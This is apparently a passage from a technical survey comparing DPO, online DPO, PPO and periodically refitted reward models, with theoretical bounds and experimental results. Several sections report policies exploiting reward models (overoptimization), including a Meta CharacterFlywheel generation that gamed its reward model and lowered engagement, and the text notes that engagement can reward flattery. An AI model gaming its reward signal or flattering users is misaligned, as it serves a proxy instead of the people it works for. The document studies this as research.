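In one experiment, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, ranked them and judged the results. DPO raised the win rate from 6.3 to 21.9 percent, and a round of online DPO added only 1.3 points. GPT-4o's labels can't be the reason for the small gain, since online DPO had helped with full-length summaries that GPT-4o also labeled.

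In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary that the model can't see. A perfect reward model would have to store the reference for every post, and any model that stored the references could copy them out. DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so the policy could still improve after the first pass.

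Both results fit the prediction, but each also has a more ordinary explanation. The policy generated the samples at a low temperature, which keeps its output close to its most likely text. With outputs only two words long, many of the 25 samples may have been identical, leaving little difference between the best and the worst. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model had no access to the hidden references for new posts, so it was probably inaccurate. An inaccurate labeler would not help the policy, however hard or easy the writing was.

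The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would determine the policy completely. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, larger than the six points in the later version's main comparison. They infer that the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. They may be right, but a shrinking gap would also have fit the theory, so this experiment hardly tests it.

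### What each model can represent

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the reward model and the policy can express the same functions. It examines which method performs better when one or both models are misspecified, given unlimited comparisons between the reference model's answers. Performance is measured by the true reward minus the KL penalty, which both methods are meant to maximize.

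One of their constructions is easy to restate in terms of answer length. Suppose that users like a one-line answer and a detailed answer equally, with a reward of 1 for each. A medium answer is too long to skim and too short to explain anything, so its reward is 0. The reference model writes each of the three a third of the time, and β is 0.1. A restricted reward model's score must be linear in length, so it must put the medium answer exactly halfway between the other two. The same constraint applies to a restricted policy's log-ratios to the reference model.

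| Which models are restricted | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward model only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The reference model itself has a value of 0.67.

When neither the reward model nor the policy is restricted, both methods find the ideal policy, which gives one-line and detailed answers about equally often and almost never gives a medium-length one.

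**Policy restricted.** The policy can favor longer answers or shorter ones, but it can't favor both extremes over the middle. Two-stage training first learns the correct rewards, then finds the best available policy, which strongly favors one extreme and, for example, nearly always writes the detailed answer. DPO instead fits the policy to the reward gaps. Both the one-line and the detailed answer should rank above the medium one, but in this policy class, widening one of those gaps narrows the other by the same amount. The closest fit has no gaps, so DPO leaves the reference model unchanged. Shi and colleagues give a similar example, with different rewards and a different β, in which online DPO ends at the same poor policy as ordinary DPO.

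If the reward model is restricted instead, DPO does better. The reward model can't score both extremes above the middle, so its best fit gives all three answers the same score. With equal scores, the second stage returns the reference model. DPO's policy is unrestricted, so it learns the ideal policy directly from the comparisons.

**Both restricted.** If the two models have matching limits, the two methods give the same policy, as in the equivalence theorem. If the limits differ, either method can give the better policy. Suppose the reward model can only score detailed answers 0.1, medium answers 0 and one-line answers −0.1. It wrongly ranks the one-line answer last, but the policy trained on it gives medium answers 24 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, and its value is 0.73, above DPO's 0.67. DPO does better if the policy class lacks only the ideal policy and can come arbitrarily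 close to it, while the reward model is still limited to length. Its advantage is then nearly the full margin in the third row of the table.

Online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and two-stage training when the reward model and the policy have the same limits. In a modified version of the example, the rewards are 24 for detailed answers, 12 for one-line answers and 0 for medium answers, β is 1, and there is a cap on how far the policy can tilt toward either extreme. A model that responds only to length can't satisfy all three comparisons, because a preference for longer answers gets "one-line beats medium" wrong. Ordinary DPO and two-stage training give that comparison full weight and end at a compromise with a value of about 15.6. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so that comparison comes up less often as the policy writes more detailed answers, and the policy moves to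 the cap, where its value is about 20.3.

In this analysis, the labels on the new pairs follow people's true preferences. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a fixed reward model labeled the pairs for online DPO, and those labels would have reflected the same compromise as before. The theoretical advantage therefore requires new human judgments or a labeler that is just as accurate on the new answers.

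An earlier paper, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), found that a weak reward model can cause a loss that more comparisons can't reduce. Its bound on how far two-stage training falls short of the highest possible reward includes a term of 2ε, where ε is the largest error that the best available reward model makes on any answer. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, this term allows a loss of up to 0.10. The corresponding term for DPO shrinks if the developer lowers β as the dataset grows, provided that the policy class contains the best policy. These are upper bounds, so the actual loss may be smaller. Ackermann and colleagues similarly trace the problem with fixed reward models to what the model can express.

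Shi and colleagues also tried the four cases on GPT-2-Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with prompts from a safety dataset. They used an existing harmlessness scorer as both the true reward and the strong reward model. For the weak reward model, they trained only the network's last block and output layer. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks.

As the theory predicts, reinforcement learning did better when the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when the reward model was weak. When both models were strong, the theory predicts a tie at the optimum, but reinforcement learning did better, and its lead was larger when the rewards were larger. Shi and colleagues had shown that the online DPO objective only approximates the true one, even with well-chosen samples, and that the error can become large when rewards are large. The two methods also differed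 when both models were weak, which they attributed to an especially weak reward model.

These experiments are a modest check on the theory. They compared reinforcement learning with online DPO, whereas the main results concern ordinary DPO. The strong reward model was perfect by construction, which no developer can achieve. Freezing layers makes a model harder to train, but the model may still be able to represent the best policy. Shi and colleagues also say they did not tune the training settings extensively.

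### How many comparisons each method needs

With limited data, the methods can differ even if both models could represent the right answer. Nika and colleagues worked out bounds for a simple setting, in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities come from a weighted sum of d_P features. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of poor coverage, the shortfall in true reward is about:

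- Two-stage training: √(d_R/n) + β × KL
- DPO: d_P/(βn) + β × KL

KL is the divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference model, so the last term is the error from staying close to the reference. Two-stage training can make this term negligible by setting β near zero, but DPO can't, because a small β makes its first term large. The best β for DPO is about √(d_P/n), which gives an error of about √(d_P/n) as well.

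The comparison therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy has more features. With a million comparisons, 1,000 reward features and 100,000 policy features, the errors are about 0.03 for two-stage training and 0.32 for DPO. If both have the same number of features, neither method has a clear advantage. If β stays fixed, DPO's first term shrinks as 1/n, faster than 1/√n, so with enough data it becomes the smaller of the two. Nika and colleagues expect policies to need more features than rewards in tasks with many dependent steps, which is similar to Swamy and colleagues' argument about judging and writing.

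Shi and colleagues go further and show that DPO can need more data even when both models have the same number of features, d. In their example, an answer consists of two tokens. For the first token, only k of the d features affect the reward, so the reward model has to find just k nonzero weights. The policy's score for the first token must also include the value of the second tokens likely to follow, and this can make every one of the d weights nonzero. It is the same soft Q-function that makes writing harder than judging. The bounds on the average squared error in the reward gaps are:

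- DPO: at least of order d/n
- Reward model: at most of order √(k log d / n)

With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.10 for DPO and 0.03 for the reward model. Above about 1.1 million comparisons, DPO has the smaller bound, because d/n falls faster than the square root.

Shi and colleagues also prove a sharper error bound, of order k log d / n, for another way of fitting the reward model. In the example this is about 0.0009, and it stays below d/n however large n becomes. But this method has to find the best set of 10 features among more than 10^33 sets, which no computer could check one by one. The proof also uses a slightly different construction from the one that gives DPO's lower bound.

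The result depends heavily on how the reward model learns. Both of its bounds require a fitting method that favors weights of zero, either by penalizing nonzero weights or by capping their number. For an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, the guarantee is of order d/n, no better than DPO's. Standard reward-model training includes no such penalty, so the advantage would have to come from the network's tendency to learn simple functions, which Swamy and colleagues also rely on. The construction also fixes the weights for the second token at their true values in advance, which removes part of the learning problem.

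In a test with GPT-2-Large and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, Shi and colleagues found that an explicit reward model was more data-efficient than DPO's implicit reward, whether the labels marked the safer answer or the better one. The finding agrees with the theory but doesn't show that sparse rewards are the cause. The implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens could produce the same pattern.

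### Which assumptions fit large models

The assumption that the reward model and the policy can express the same functions is reasonable when they start from the same checkpoint, as they often do. It fits less well when the reward model is much smaller, as in a 2022 OpenAI system Shi and colleagues mention, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They still expect the policy to be the misspecified model more often, because it must represent the more complicated function.

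Strict misspecification is probably not the main problem for either model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a policy of only 1.4 billion parameters memorized random labels almost perfectly, so large networks are flexible enough to fit their training data. Many functions fit the same data, and which one a network learns matters more. The four cases are still a useful guide if "weak" means that a model could represent the right function but learns the wrong one from the available data.

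All of these results also assume the Bradley–Terry model, so they don't cover preferences that form cycles.

The sample-size formulas can't predict results for real models. Swamy and colleagues' smaller experiment used 1.4 billion weights and about 92,900 pairs, so d/n is roughly 15,000. The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a bound that large is uninformative. Networks evidently learn from far fewer comparisons than they have weights, so the number of effective features must be much smaller, but nobody has measured it for the reward model or the policy. The formulas do suggest that a reward model should help most when datasets are small relative to the models, as current ones are, if the reward is simpler than the policy.

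Whether judging an answer is simpler than writing one depends on the task. Readers can often tell a good summary from a bad one at a glance. When judging takes as much knowledge as writing, as with the hidden references, there is less reason to expect a separate reward model to help. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger advantage on long tasks that require planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents, but their evidence comes from short summaries by models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

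Shi and colleagues offer a yardstick that applies to both methods. Two-stage training returns the best available policy for an explicit reward model, and DPO returns the best policy for its own implicit one. If the policy can represent the best policy for either reward, the better method is the one whose reward has the smaller value of:

average of [(true reward gap) − (estimated reward gap)]², over pairs of answers from the resulting policy

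Ordinary reward-model training minimizes error on pairs of answers from the dataset. A reward model can therefore fit those pairs better than DPO does and still produce a worse policy, if the reward model's errors are larger on the answers the policy generates.

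## Experiments comparing direct and two-stage training

No theory predicts how large each reward's errors will be for a real model, so developers have to compare finished policies. Recent comparisons have reached different conclusions about which method works better.

### Results since 2025

Ackermann and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning on summarization (TL;DR) and on short chat requests (AlpacaFarm). For each starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled 278,496 pairs of that policy's own answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The table shows the finished policies' win rates against the datasets' reference answers, as judged by the same gold model.

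| Task and policy | Before training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO) |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% |

DPO and PPO each won three of the six comparisons. The first row averages three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points for DPO and 2.7 for PPO, so PPO's 19-point lead there is reliable. Every other row comes from a single run.

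The summarization rows are weak evidence that DPO overtakes reinforcement learning as models grow. To save memory, the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained against a 1-billion-parameter reward model, while the other policies had reward models of their own size. Ono and colleagues' plain Dr. GRPO runs on the same task showed the opposite trend for reinforcement learning, with a much higher win rate for Pythia 2.8B than for Pythia 1B. When Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model during training, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy reached 75.4 percent, so its size did not limit it to the 47.3 percent it reached with PPO.

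*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared many more algorithms, in about 240 training runs that shared one codebase. It started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are versions of GRPO with different losses.

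| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |
| GSPO | 19.9% | 39.6% | not run |
| CISPO | 0.2% | 5.2% | not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, which Li presents as the advantage of online reinforcement learning. But the other two versions of GRPO did worse than DPO at both sizes, although their scores at 1.5 billion come from earlier checkpoints. Researchers who tested only GSPO would have concluded that DPO was better.

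Changing the DPO loss helped much less. Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants, running each method five times. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But SimPO was the best method tested at 7 billion parameters, so a ranking from small models may not hold for larger ones.

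Some of these differences reflect answer formatting more than mathematical ability. The 3-billion-parameter starting model got 62.9 percent of the problems right under a lenient rule for finding the answer in the text, but only 10.7 percent under the strict rule that Li used for the comparison. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five of the methods scored within 0.54 points of one another at 1.5 billion parameters, and SGRPO came fourth. The study also provides little evidence about reward models fitted to human preferences, because math answers are either right or wrong.

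### Fresh answers and explicit rewards

DPO and PPO differ in at least two ways. PPO uses an explicit reward model and trains the policy on answers generated during training, while DPO uses an implicit reward and typically trains on a fixed set of answers. Comparing their results therefore can't show which difference mattered. Tuning one method more carefully than the other can distort the comparison further.

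Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed one complication by using the same loss, IPO, for both policies. The offline policy trained on the dataset's answers, and the online policy trained on its own. They compared the two at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, so that neither could score higher just by moving further from it. They evaluated the results with a gold preference model on four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

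Both the online and offline policies improved at first and then declined as the KL divergence grew. The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same divergence, and higher peak win rates on all four datasets. The gap was largest on summarization and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one set for the online method.

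They also tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the variety nor the quality of the dataset's answers accounted for it, and larger policies didn't remove it. The offline policies were better at ranking pairs of answers but worse at writing answers. Offline training improved when the dataset's answers came from a policy close to the starting one.

The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers, because the online policy also learned from an explicit preference model's labels. The new answers needed labels, and this model, trained on the original pairs, supplied them.

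Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy help to separate the two. The win rates already given for ordinary and online DPO can be rearranged by the source of the answers and the source of the labels:

| | No explicit reward model | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's answers | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Fresh answers | 66.8% | 72.7% |

Using an explicit reward model added about 5 points on the dataset's answers and 6 on fresh ones. Using fresh answers added about 3.5 points without an explicit reward model and 5 with one. The reward model and the fresh answers both seem to matter, and their effects are roughly additive.

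The four cells aren't perfectly comparable, because the explicit model supplied probabilities for the dataset's answers but only hard labels for the fresh ones. With an explicit labeler, the gain from fresh answers took three rounds to appear. The win rate was 41.2 percent after one round and 61.8 percent after two, both below ordinary DPO, and 72.7 percent after three.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explicit reward model's estimates on two larger policies, without generating new answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1 to 17.6 percent for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.3 percent for Llama-3-8B. Llama's unadjusted win rate was slightly lower than with ordinary DPO, at 15.3 percent against 15.5 percent. At this model size, an explicit reward seems to help only slightly when the answers are fixed.

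Instead of generating fresh answers, researchers can use fewer resources by giving more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Ackermann and colleagues tested one such method, weighted preference optimization (WPO). Compared with DPO, it scored 3.3 points higher for Pythia 1B on summarization but 3.1 lower for Qwen2.5 on chat, and the other differences were 1.5 points or less. They point out that WPO's weights are correct only if the starting policy gives every answer the same probability. Better weights might help more, but reweighting can't supply answers missing from the dataset.

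### How much tuning matters

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that how well PPO is implemented can determine whether it outperforms DPO. At the time, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while developers of well-known commercial chatbots used PPO. Xu and colleagues suspected that academic versions of PPO were poorly tuned.

Three changes were added to a basic version, one after another. Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch. Larger batches make each update less noisy. The last change averages the reference model's weights with the policy's, so that the reference model slowly follows the policy and the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy too close to its starting point. The table shows the results on introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark. The policy was the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, and a problem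 counted as solved if any of five programs passed the tests.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% |

On programming tasks, basic PPO scored 16 points below iterative DPO, and tuned PPO scored 10 points above it. These experiments don't test a learned reward model, because the reward for PPO and the labels for DPO both came from running the programs on test cases.

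Tuning mattered much less on Anthropic's dialogue data, where PPO did use a learned reward model. A separate reward model gave basic PPO a score of 0.706, tuned PPO 0.718, DPO 0.611, and iterative DPO 0.678. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated tuned PPO better than DPO in 42 percent of cases, worse in 30 percent, and tied in the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 percent and lost 28 percent.

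DPO's results also depended heavily on the starting policy and the training pairs. On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe answers 55.4 percent of the time when it started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy fine-tuned on unrelated instructions. Fine-tuning that policy on the dataset's safe answers first raised this to 71.8 percent. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8 percent, and also removing pairs with two safe ones raised it to 95.8 percent but made the answers less helpful. PPO reached 99.5 percent from the original starting policy. Iterative DPO, with a learned reward model labeling fresh answers, reached 99.9 percent after four rounds, but its answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

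Xu and colleagues link DPO's weakness to answers that the dataset doesn't cover. They prove that any policy PPO can find by fully optimizing a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that other policies minimize it too. In their example, DPO can give a probability of 0.9 to an answer that is in no labeled pair and that the reference model never writes. PPO can't, because the KL penalty would be infinite. A real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so in practice the penalty strongly discourages PPO from favoring such an answer but doesn't make it impossible.

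The tuning in the newer comparison by Ackermann and colleagues probably favored DPO. They chose DPO's β from four values on the Pythia 1B summarization task but used a default β of 0.05 for PPO. A later test showed that 0.03 would have given PPO a higher gold score. They also stopped DPO at 100,000 training samples because longer training made it worse, while PPO ran for 300,000. PPO still won clearly with Pythia 1B, but better tuning might have changed the result with the larger Pythia models.

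Li used the same learning rate and several other settings for every method, but a learning rate that suits DPO may be too low or too high for SimPO or GRPO. A fairer test would give each method the same number of trial runs and choose its settings on separate validation prompts.

### Data, reward models and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of algorithm matters compared with the rest of the training setup. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and averaged results over 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

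The choice of preference data had the largest effect. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training and between 51.5 and 61.0 after DPO, depending on which of 14 datasets was used. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback in which a language model had rated each answer separately on several qualities. The worst was a set of Chatbot Arena votes, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

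Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO and PPO on five datasets, using the same labels for both. PPO's average score was higher on all five, but only by 0.7 points overall.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The differences on some skills were larger than the average difference. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point advantage in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where it scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

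A reward model's improvement in selecting answers may not carry over to policy training. With best-of-16 selection from the frozen policy, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the gain from 5.8 to 10.3 points on the benchmarks that require written answers. With PPO, the same replacement raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because math scores improved.

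Ivison and colleagues also varied the unlabeled prompts used for PPO. With GSM8K's training questions as prompts, the larger reward models raised accuracy on the benchmark from 46 percent to as much as 62 percent. The smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with these prompts than with those from its own training data. Adding math and coding prompts to a general mixture did not improve the overall average. Extra prompts are thus most useful when they match the target task and the reward model can score the answers accurately.

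A smaller test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. One sentence in the paper calls DPO the better method here, but both reported PPO scores are higher. With a mixed set of prompts, PPO fell to 58.9, far below DPO, so the choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

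### What each comparison isolates

The table sorts the comparisons by what differed between the two sides.

| Comparison | Explicit or implicit reward | Fresh or fixed answers | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, DPO and PPO | Differs | Differs | Favored DPO |
| Xu and colleagues, DPO and PPO on dialogue | Differs | Differs | Extensive for PPO |
| Ivison and colleagues, DPO and PPO | Differs | Differs | Earlier recipes for both |
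| Tang and colleagues, offline and online IPO | Explicit labeler online only | Differs | Favored offline |
| Zhang and colleagues, DPO with and without explicit estimates | Differs | Both fixed | Same basic settings |
| Zhang and colleagues, online DPO with either labeler | Differs | Both fresh | Same basic settings |
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary DPO and online DPO with an implicit labeler | Both implicit | Differs | Same basic settings |

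Only Zhang and colleagues' experiments vary the kind of reward and the source of the answers one at a time, but they used small Pythia models. The larger comparisons are closer to what developers do, but they can only show which complete recipe worked better. None of these studies used human judges to compare the finished policies.

### When labels are scarce

Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the Pythia 1B summarization experiment with smaller sets of preference pairs. DPO and WPO produced better policies than the reinforcement-learning methods when there were few pairs, but worse ones when there were more. This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found explicit reward models more data-efficient than DPO's implicit reward.

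Shi and colleagues measured how accurately each reward ranked answers, while Ackermann and colleagues measured the quality of the final policy. With few labels, even the more accurate reward model has many errors, and PPO, unlike DPO, keeps searching for answers that exploit them.

Other results fit this explanation. Swamy and colleagues' online DPO kept its lead on small datasets, but it trained only briefly on a single batch of fresh answers, so the policy had less chance to exploit the reward model than in a long PPO run. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with flipped labels, iterative DPO fell behind ordinary DPO only when the labels were nearly random. An explicit reward model seems to help until its labels become too unreliable, and heavier optimization probably lowers the error rate at which it stops helping.

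This remains a conjecture, because no experiment has measured both reward accuracy and policy quality on the same small datasets. Researchers could train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy at several dataset sizes, from 1,000 to about 300,000 preference pairs. At each size, they would measure the accuracy of the reward model and of DPO's implicit reward, both on held-out pairs from the dataset and on answers from the trained policies. They would also train one policy with PPO and another with online DPO, tune every method equally, use several random seeds, and record the gold win rate as the KL divergence grows during training.

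If PPO first outperformed DPO and then fell behind as the divergence grew, overoptimization would explain the apparent conflict, and stopping earlier would remove it. If the explicit reward were more accurate on the dataset's pairs but less accurate on the policies' own answers, its data efficiency would not extend to the text it scores during PPO training. If it were more accurate on both but PPO still did worse than DPO at every divergence, the problem would be in the PPO training, for example in its settings or in a low reward variance.

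## Refitting the reward model between rounds of policy training

A reward model loses accuracy as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was fitted to. One remedy is to keep refitting it. The developer trains the policy for a while against a fixed reward model, refits the reward model to the policy's current answers, and then resumes policy training with the new scores. Only one model changes at a time, unlike in step-by-step co-training.

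*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version of the loop. In each round, the current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, a labeler picks the better one, and the pair joins all the earlier pairs. The reward model is then the function r that minimizes:

Bradley–Terry loss on all pairs so far − α × (the best objective value that any policy could reach under r)

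The second term matters when several reward functions fit the labels about equally well. It favors a reward function under which some policy would score very well. The policy then tries promising answers that have few labels, and the next labels show whether those answers are good. Practical systems collect thousands of labels per round instead of one.

Refitting on the same pairs with the same loss would give much the same reward model, so developers have to change the data or the loss between rounds. They can pay for new human labels, change how much each old label counts, or generate labels automatically.

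### New human labels

Before this approach was applied to chatbots, Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train agents on video games and simulated robots, with people comparing short clips of the agents' behavior. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start rather than throughout training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on endlessly.

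*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, periodically retraining the reward model on new labels from people who picked the best of four answers. Retraining can shift or stretch the reward model's scores, and stretching them changes how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's answers.

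By 2022, Anthropic was updating its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Anthropic's developers did this to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where they had few labeled answers. Meta built five versions of its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, collecting new preference pairs from the latest models between versions.

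*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team at Meta built 15 generations of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, from January 2024 to April 2025. After deploying each generation, the team collected conversations, had annotators compare alternative replies, and trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the updated data. They then trained the next policy starting again from Llama 3.1, with supervised fine-tuning partly on replies that the reward model had scored highly, then a little DPO, and finally reinforcement learning.

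Seven of the eight generations released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how often people engaged and 19.4 percent in how much.

The twelfth generation was the exception. On prompts from ordinary users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous generation's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, against 50 to 65 percent for successful generations. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 percent. In the live test, the amount of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had exploited the reward model. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60 percent and treat 65 percent as the limit. The next three generations stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again.

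That limit is based on a single failure. The reward models also overstated progress in ordinary rounds. Before the launch, human judges preferred each new generation to the last in 50.2 to 52.5 percent of comparisons, while the reward models predicted 53.6 to 57.6 percent. Engagement is a questionable goal, since people may keep talking to a model that flatters them. Because the data, the reward models and the policy all changed with each generation, these results don't isolate the effect of refitting.

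### A controlled test of fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated refitting in a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labeled pairs and trained the policy against it with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

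After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high divergence, even when the fourth reward model was trained only on the newest 1,000 labels and the policy restarted from the supervised model. That reward model had as many labels as the first, so the improvement probably came from labeling a more recent policy's answers.

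The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The average scores also showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the gold model, the gap between them grew again at high divergence in every round. The models were very small, and the KL penalty was so weak (β = 0.0001) that the policy could move much further than most developers would allow.

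### Reweighting old labels

New labels take time and money. As an alternative, Ackermann and colleagues proposed refitting the reward model on the original pairs, but giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to write. If π₁ is the starting policy and π_i the current one, the weight of a pair is:

w = [π_i(y_w|x) × π_i(y_l|x)] / [π₁(y_w|x) × π₁(y_l|x)]

This technique is called importance weighting. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the ratio.

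In the three-answer example, suppose the starting policy is the reference model and the current policy is the best policy for β = 1:

| Pair | Chance under starting policy | Chance under current policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.18 × 0.29 = 0.05 | 0.35 |
| First and third | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.18 × 0.53 = 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Second and third | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.29 × 0.53 = 0.15 | 2.58 |

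The comparison between the two better answers now counts about seven times as much as the one between the two worse answers. With unlimited pairs, minimizing the weighted loss gives the reward model most accurate on the current policy's answers, even if the model is misspecified.

Real answers are much longer, which makes the weights extreme. If every token in two 100-token answers became 5 percent more likely, the pair's weight would be 1.05^200, or about 17,000, and a few such pairs could dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest possible weight. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so a tenfold increase in that weight requires about a hundred times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

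To control this, they flatten the weights:

flattened weight = [w / (α + (1 − α) × w)]^η

With α = 0.9, the part in brackets can't exceed 10. Raising it to a small power η then pulls all the weights toward 1. This makes the fit less noisy, but it no longer guarantees finding the best reward model for the current policy.

The language-model experiments used η = 0.001, which makes the weights almost equal. By this formula, no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that has become e^100 times less likely still gets a weight of 0.90. The refitted reward model should therefore be close to one trained on the same pairs without weights.

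Stronger weighting didn't clearly help. With η = 0.03 and α = 1, that unlikely pair would have a weight of only 0.05, but the win rate was 72.2 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the main setting. Intermediate η values of 0.003 and 0.01 gave win rates of 70.0 and 74.3 percent. These were single runs. Ordinary PPO scored 64.4 percent.

### Where the gains come from

In the main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit, they reset PPO's critic and the optimizer's running averages, which no longer matched the new scores. They also changed the reference for the KL penalty from the original policy to the policy at the start of the round, because they expected the refitted reward model to be most accurate near that newer policy.

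The table shows the resulting win rates next to those already given for a fixed reward model. Two rounds involve one refit, and three involve two.

| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
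| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Refitting the reward model over three rounds of policy training beat keeping it fixed in every row of the table, although the gains on chat were small. The gain in the first row was 10.7 points, well above the variation between random seeds. In a longer run with one seed, the win rate reached 74.4 percent after four rounds and 74.9 percent after five. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the method also raised the win rate, from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

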